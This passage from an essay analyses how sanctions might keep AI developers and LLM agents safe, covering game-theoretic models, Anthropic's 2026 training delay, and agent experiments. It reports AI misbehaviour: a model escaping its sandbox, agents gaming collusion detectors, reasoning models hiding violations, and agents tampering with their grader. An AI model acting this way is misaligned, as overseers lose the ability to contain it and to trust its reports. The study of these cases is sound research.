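In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) calculates such waiting times for users who choose between two AI agents. One agent seeks their approval, and the other weighs harm to the community and sometimes refuses requests. Users copy each other by the same rule. If the critical share is below one half, the harm-minimizing agent is guaranteed the better odds of taking over once the community is larger than 1/(1/2 − x*), which is 10 users when the critical share is 40%. But the time until it takes over grows exponentially with the community's size. If it has to take over before a shared resource such as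 computing power or users' patience runs out, a much larger supply of that resource allows only a slightly larger community.

The exponential waiting time also applies to developers. In the mutual policing example, it grows roughly as e^(0.25N), so every four additional developers almost triple it. The rest of the result is about users, of whom there are more than a billion. Lewis-Sandy counts users who merely repeat each other's opinions as fewer people, but a large public would still behave more like the fifty developers than the five. Users who had settled on careful products could therefore stabilize an industry that might otherwise drop its standards by accident. They could also keep using an agent whose idea of harm was wrong, since in the model nothing displaces the agent once everybody uses it.

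### When hurting a rival pays

In a small group, a developer can also get ahead by losing less than the others. Suppose that it spends k to cost one rival p. The average payoff of the other N − 1 developers falls by p/(N − 1), so the developer's position relative to them improves when

p/(N − 1) > k

In the running example, an enforcer spends 5 and has a 50% chance of bringing a penalty of 40 on a violator, so k is 5 and p is 20 on average. With four developers, the other three lose an average of 6.7, which is more than the enforcer loses. With five, the enforcer and the others lose the same on average, and with fifty, the enforcer loses 4.6 more than the others. Punishment that would put an enforcer well behind in a crowded market can therefore give it an advantage among three or four firms, even if the violator never reforms.

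This only partly solves the problem of second-order free-riders. Among four developers, the enforcer loses 5, the violator loses 20 and the two bystanders lose nothing. The enforcer loses less than the average of 6.25 but falls behind both bystanders, which are now the firms most worth copying. Only a group of two developers has no bystander to benefit.

The condition also doesn't depend on what the rival has done, so spending 5 to take 20 from a constrained developer improves a company's position as much as doing the same to an unsafe one. Biologists call this spite, and W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1970 that selection can favour it in small populations. A developer might sue a careful competitor on weak grounds or hire away its safety team just to slow it down. Lawful penalties can serve the same purpose if a company lobbies for a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself. Having few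 developers therefore makes enforcement cheaper, but no more likely to target the unsafe ones.

Reputation might encourage developers to sanction unsafe rivals rather than safe ones. In a 2012 model by Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen, players could punish defectors, cooperators, everybody or nobody, and others could learn how they had punished before. Punishing defectors then benefited the punisher, because opportunists cooperated with players known to do it. Punishing cooperators gave nobody a reason to cooperate. Frontier developers know each other well enough for this to work, provided that outsiders can tell a sanction from sabotage. But Nikiforakis's experiment, described earlier, suggests that an enforcer everyone can identify is also easier to retaliate against.

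### Hubs and followers

Frontier developers also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the race on networks, where each team races only its neighbours. The results hardly changed on a grid where every team had four neighbours, but they changed a great deal on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours and most teams have few. Unsafe behaviour was less common on scale-free networks at nearly all levels of risk, and even less common when a team's rivals also raced one another.

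A simplified case shows why hubs can help. Suppose a hub races four small firms that race nobody else, payoffs add up across races, and the disaster probability is 0.6. With the race model's payoffs, if everyone is safe, the hub earns 50 from each race, or 200 in total. If one small firm becomes unsafe, that firm earns 60 while the hub still earns 150 from the other three, so the firm will probably copy the hub and become safe again.

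An unsafe hub does even better at first, earning 240 from four safe firms. But those firms earn nothing and soon copy it, after which the hub earns only 120. Once followers have copied their hubs, a safe hub therefore earns more than an unsafe one, so other hubs do better to copy the safe one.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole industry by intervening with a minority of firms. This is plausible for the many smaller companies that adopt the leading developers' tests and policies. The conclusion is less useful at the frontier, where every developer competes with every other, so no firm is a hub with more competitors than the rest. The safe hub's advantage also comes from sharing in several prizes. If the race is for a single prize, a hub can win only that one, and its size makes it harder for others to punish.

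### Companies that look ahead

The most serious objection to all these models is that they assume developers copy each other at random, whereas five companies with lawyers and strategists can negotiate and predict how rivals will respond. Suppose that each constrained developer pays 10 a year for safety and gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all are constrained, each earns 10 a year. A developer that drops its constraints earns 16 for a year, and then nothing if the other four drop theirs in response. Compared with staying constrained, it gains 6 once and loses 10 in every later year. The threat of that response therefore deters it, without fines or spending on enforcement, if a second year is more than 60% likely.

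Such bargains are much easier with few participants. If each developer has a 90% chance of being willing, as in the earlier example, a group of five would all sign 59% of the time, but a group of fifty only 0.5%. However, the threat fails when there may be no later year to carry it out in, as near the end of the race model, where each team had reason to withdraw first. Foresight therefore makes a safety agreement more stable while the prize is distant, but less stable when it is close.

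Frontier developers also still copy each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to encourage this. When recruits choose the company because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and he writes that those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its value. He also argues that a leader that pulls others towards its safety practices also pulls them towards superintelligence.

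### Anthropic's six-week delay

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced a greater sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related work. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

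Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company should know more when training starts than it would have in November.

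If the forecast is right, the delay slowed Anthropic only a little and gave the public little extra time, so it is a poor test of whether burdensome constraints can spread from one developer to others. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, but one morning is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before.

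Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, as an experiment. He proposes a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Anthropic has thus accepted the shorter wait alone and left the longer one until its rivals must accept it too, as one would expect of a company that looks ahead.

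A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a reason for not going further alone. Suppose that AI turns out well 80% of the time if Anthropic leads and 60% of the time if somebody else does. A delay that raises the 80% to 85% is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. A rival that trusts itself more than it trusts Anthropic would do this calculation differently, and every developer may have a similar reason not to fall behind.

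### How the rivals responded

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability. The heads of rivals OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him within a day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would involve a sacrifice but thought it worthwhile (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

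OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay at OpenAI to September and gives a similar cause. Anthropic was therefore the first of the two to slow down without an incident of its own. The order of events does not show that either company copied the other, since both were reacting to the same rapid progress.

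Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Lotz reports that they also propose shared safety standards. These proposals are terms for a joint agreement and don't commit OpenAI to match Anthropic's six weeks.

Negotiation may well describe these companies better than imitation, but it hasn't yet produced a deal. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when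 its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader has the most to gain from a pause that freezes positions, even if its concern is sincere.

Rivals also need to know that a delay is real before they can respond with their own. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the six weeks for later stages of training it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from an essay whether that is the case. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the access of an employee, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier company. If these evaluators could see training schedules and confirm the dates to competitors, a developer could promise to wait for as long as the others did.

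## Do AI agents punish, and do they respond to punishment?

A penalty can affect AI agents in three ways. An agent that reads about a fine in its prompt can reason about the consequences and change its plans, as a company executive might. Developers can apply the penalty during training, which changes the model so it behaves differently even when its prompt doesn't mention a fine. Operators can also stop deploying agents that incur penalties and make more copies of the others, which removes an agent whether or not it understands what a fine is.

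Most experiments test only the first route, reasoning in context, usually by having several copies of a language model play games that economists designed for people.

### Agents that can choose a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 extra tokens punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent took three tokens from a punished agent or gave one to a rewarded agent.

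If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. Six punishment tokens, for instance one from each of the other agents, take away 18 tokens and make this unprofitable. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind.

| Players | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
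|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished. All the models preferred rewards to punishment, although a token spent on reward changes the recipient's payoff by only a third as much as one spent on punishment. The two o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, often contributed little or nothing. o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions, and in one explanation it wrote that this group had no means of enforcing cooperation, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

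In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' own results, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, which complicates their conclusion that reasoning models are worse at cooperating. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Sanctions also used up much of what o3-mini gained by cooperating. At medium effort, its contributions should have brought each agent about 46.6 tokens a round, but agents averaged only 41.5, barely more than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment accounts for the shortfall of about five tokens, because rewards only move tokens between agents.

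### Small models that do not adjust

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the public goods game from the 16-city study using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model. Each player had 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and the game was run with and without punishment. People contribute about twelve tokens more in the final round when they can punish, but every size of Qwen contributed slightly less with punishment than without it.

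| Players | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
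| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave the least without punishment, could not have raised its contribution by more than 12.0 tokens. Punishment also prevents a decline in people's contributions, which fall by about 0.9 tokens a round when nobody can punish. Qwen had no such decline to prevent, since its contributions rose slightly over the rounds. Still, a sanction that worked should have raised contributions at least somewhat.

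Three model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the reverse. Punishing high contributors wasn't revenge here, as it often seems to be among people. The punishment an agent received in one round was barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), and the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions punished the most generous players in the first round, before anybody could have had a grievance. Teo warns that this targeting is unstable, and that the software counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

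The most likely explanation is that these models don't revise their play as the game goes on. When Teo asked the largest one how much it would give at different levels of giving by the others, its answer rose by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token they gave, much as people's answers do. But it did not adjust this way from round to round, and it usually contributed its normal amount even when told that the round was the last. The prompts also asked only for a number, which left the models little room to work out what a fine implied.

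### Groups with a manager

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models in groups of five over 20 rounds. Each agent again had 20 tokens, and each token put into the project paid 0.32 to every member. One agent was the manager and could spend up to ten tokens a round on punishments and up to ten on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent on punishment took three from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gave a worker three.

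Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% of cases with one. However, the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and the groups in the 16% condition could not. Seyedin and colleagues also tested messages separately, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Share of cases in which the agent contributed anything | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
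|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% or 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Most of the improvement came with the messages. Grok has two figures in the first column because two sets of trials under apparently identical conditions gave different results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% in one set and 55.5% in the other. With only five trials per condition, small differences mean little. Even an agent that gave only one token out of 20 counted as cooperating.

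Mixed groups of five different models provide better evidence that a manager helps, because the models could exchange messages with or without one. Removing the elected manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that didn't. The manager could give rewards as well as punishments, so these are estimates of their combined effect.

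The managers also needed supervision. When the job paid five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer other agents private deals, which they had not done when it was unpaid. Single-model groups held 27 elections and never replaced the manager. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about contributions when everyone could see who had punished whom, but broke 2% to 4% of them when punishment was anonymous. These differences are small, but they suggest that anonymity has a disadvantage even though it protects enforcers from retaliation. Agents may be less honest if nobody explains publicly what a punishment was for.

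Agents can use sanctions when assigned to, but they may not think of giving up their own resources to punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have. Across 30 runs they proposed many penalties, but always left the simulation or an overseer to impose them. A computer search that evolved rules by trial and error did find one that had agents use their own resources to punish one another. If agents generally expect an authority to do the punishing, designers will have to build in peer enforcement.

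### Published rules with automatic fines

Pierucci and colleagues tested such an authority by using their governance graph in a simulated market. Two agents ran competing firms that each made two products, in a setting modelled on an earlier 50-round experiment. The firms could collude without communicating if each took over one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, for 90 runs under each of three regimes.

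| Regime | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published rules with fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the third regime, a program checked production figures for signs of collusion and took 35% of a firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. These penalties were meant to make the expected sanction at least as large as the gain from collusion, the same condition as qF > c.

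The threat of punishment alone did not stop agents from breaking the rules. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, an average of almost five fines a run. But unlike the agents that Teo tested, these agents responded to punishment. The fines were heavy, nobody had to give up earnings to impose them, and each agent received a notice every round with its current standing and how to recover.

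No group of agents received the notices without the fines, so the improvement could come partly from the repeated guidance. The program also checked for the same patterns of concentration and specialization that the researchers used to measure collusion, so an agent that found another way to keep prices high could have escaped both the program and the researchers' measure. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming.

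### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Agents can neglect safety even when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the models to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

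In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. Each combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

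Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a problem outside their own part of it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical adjustment, since the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random.

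The pattern resembles second-order free-riding, because every agent benefits if someone checks the whole system, but each leaves the checking to the others. However, the coders weren't competing and gained nothing by staying silent. They seem to have followed their instructions too narrowly, which is a reason to change the instructions before trying penalties. Peer review, group chat and telling every coder that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This raised the score 32 points above an ordinary team's.

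The results were weaker in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A good result with one model or task therefore doesn't reliably predict the result with another. Regulators may find it more useful to know that a fine on the company that deploys a team of agents can work even if none of the agents would respond to one, because the company can appoint a safety lead.

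### Agents that never hear about the fine

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents could not have reasoned about the penalty for wrong answers, because the experimenters never told them about fines or bankruptcy, gave them no feedback and left them no memory of earlier rounds. Accuracy still rose to 94%, though selection may not be the only reason. When the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so up to half of the rise to 94% could reflect the way the model rewrites prompts.

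This is why an agent's failure to respond to a fine in its prompt is weak evidence of how sanctions affect redeployment. An agent that ignores fines still pays them, earns less and attracts fewer users. But selection requires differences between agents that persist when the agents are copied, so it would have had no effect in Teo's groups, where every player was the same model with the same instructions. Conversely, an agent that behaves well because a notice reminds it every round may stop behaving well once the notices end.

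The experimenters imposed the fines in Pilgrim's market, so the agents also spent nothing to punish others. It is harder to tell whether selection would preserve agents that spend their own resources on punishment. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early attempt to find out. Twelve agents played 12 rounds in which one player could give resources to another, and the recipient got double the amount given. The richest six survived into the next generation, six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process ran for ten generations. Letting agents spend resources to punish others raised the earnings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not those of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The agents knew that only the best half would survive, so the experiment combined selection with reasoning in context.

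Later work covers newer models and more games but mostly studies cooperation, not punishment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated populations in which successful strategies gradually replace others, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *CoopEval* (2026), selection combined with mechanisms such as binding contracts led to cooperative outcomes 90% to 100% of the time. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, however, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games in groups of 64. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games. Cooperation between pairs of agents may not survive in the large populations that companies are starting to deploy.

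In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what happens when people keep or drop each copy of an agent based on that copy's own actions. Suppose that a shortcut succeeds in 80% of generations, and only the copies that took it reproduce. In the other 20%, people drop every copy that took it and keep the rest. A lineage that always takes the shortcut dies out the first time people object. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run takes the shortcut with 80% of its copies and follows the rule with 20%. Severe but occasional sanctions would thus eliminate agents that always violate the rule, and leave agents that violate it most of the time.

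This result depends on how harsh each outcome is. If violators keep a fifth of their copies when people object, always taking the shortcut becomes the best strategy again. But if rule-followers keep half of their copies when the shortcut succeeds, selection removes all violations, as long as the shortcut succeeds in at most half of generations. The second case seems closer to ordinary business, where a careful agent that loses one job usually gets others. Sanctions may therefore work better if operators also tolerate agents that finish less work because they follow the rules.

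### Penalties during training

Brennan and colleagues also studied whether later training undoes good conduct. They first trained small neural networks in an environment where people sometimes rewarded completing a task and sometimes rewarded following a rule, with about 139 examples of each kind of situation. They then moved the networks to an environment that rewarded only completing the task. After fewer than four new examples per situation, networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, but trained only on the newest example, broke the rule more than 97% of the time, even in situations where people had never rewarded breaking it. A similar network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule only 12% of the time after 21 new examples per situation.

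An idealized learner that only counts its experiences needs about as many contrary examples to reverse a habit as it needed to form it, or 139 here. The first violation comes much sooner, typically after about √(2 × 139 × ln 2) ≈ 14 contrary examples. A developer that watches for the first violation may therefore have time to correct the training before the habit is lost. But these networks received only two numbers as input, and nobody has shown that language models forget in the same way.

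Training can also teach an agent to conceal violations, as it did with the reasoning models that hid their misbehaviour. Pierucci and colleagues propose using the warnings and fines from their market as training feedback, but they haven't tested this. In their experiment, fines changed behaviour while the rules were in force, but a model trained on those fines might either stop colluding or learn to collude in ways the program can't detect.

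### An experiment that could decide the matter

Repeating the same games with newer models would not be enough. *CoopEval* suggests that models may do best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because their training data contain so much about it, and an agent that recognizes a well-known game may repeat the standard answer. The studies also used different prompts. Seyedin and colleagues told agents to maximize their own earnings, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. Guzman Piedrahita's group ran its models between January and March 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

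A decisive experiment would give agents realistic paid work, such as writing software, in which a safety check takes time they could spend on other jobs. Inspectors would catch a known share of skipped checks, and the researchers would set the expected sanction below what agents lose by checking in some populations and above it in others. One group of agents would read about the sanction, a second would train on it, and a third would know nothing about it but would lose copies whenever its agents were caught. A fourth would lose copies at random, as in Pilgrim's neutral market.

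Each population would run for many generations, starting with either 5% or 95% of its agents constrained. If the theory is right, inspections with a large enough expected sanction should make constrained agents spread from either start. Other populations would have no inspectors, but their agents could give up some of their payoff to report each other. Constrained agents should then spread only from the 95% start. If they died out even from that start, peer enforcement would look unworkable for agents. If they died out even when inspections gave them the higher payoff, the theory's payoffs would be missing something important about how agents spread.

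The agents would also need a chance to interfere with enforcement, which players in a public goods game don't have because they can't bribe the experimenter or change the record of fines. Brennan and colleagues report that when about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board during the July 2026 security test, much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Independent evaluators would therefore have to measure safety with tests the agents had never seen, then switch the sanctions off to see how long careful behaviour lasts.
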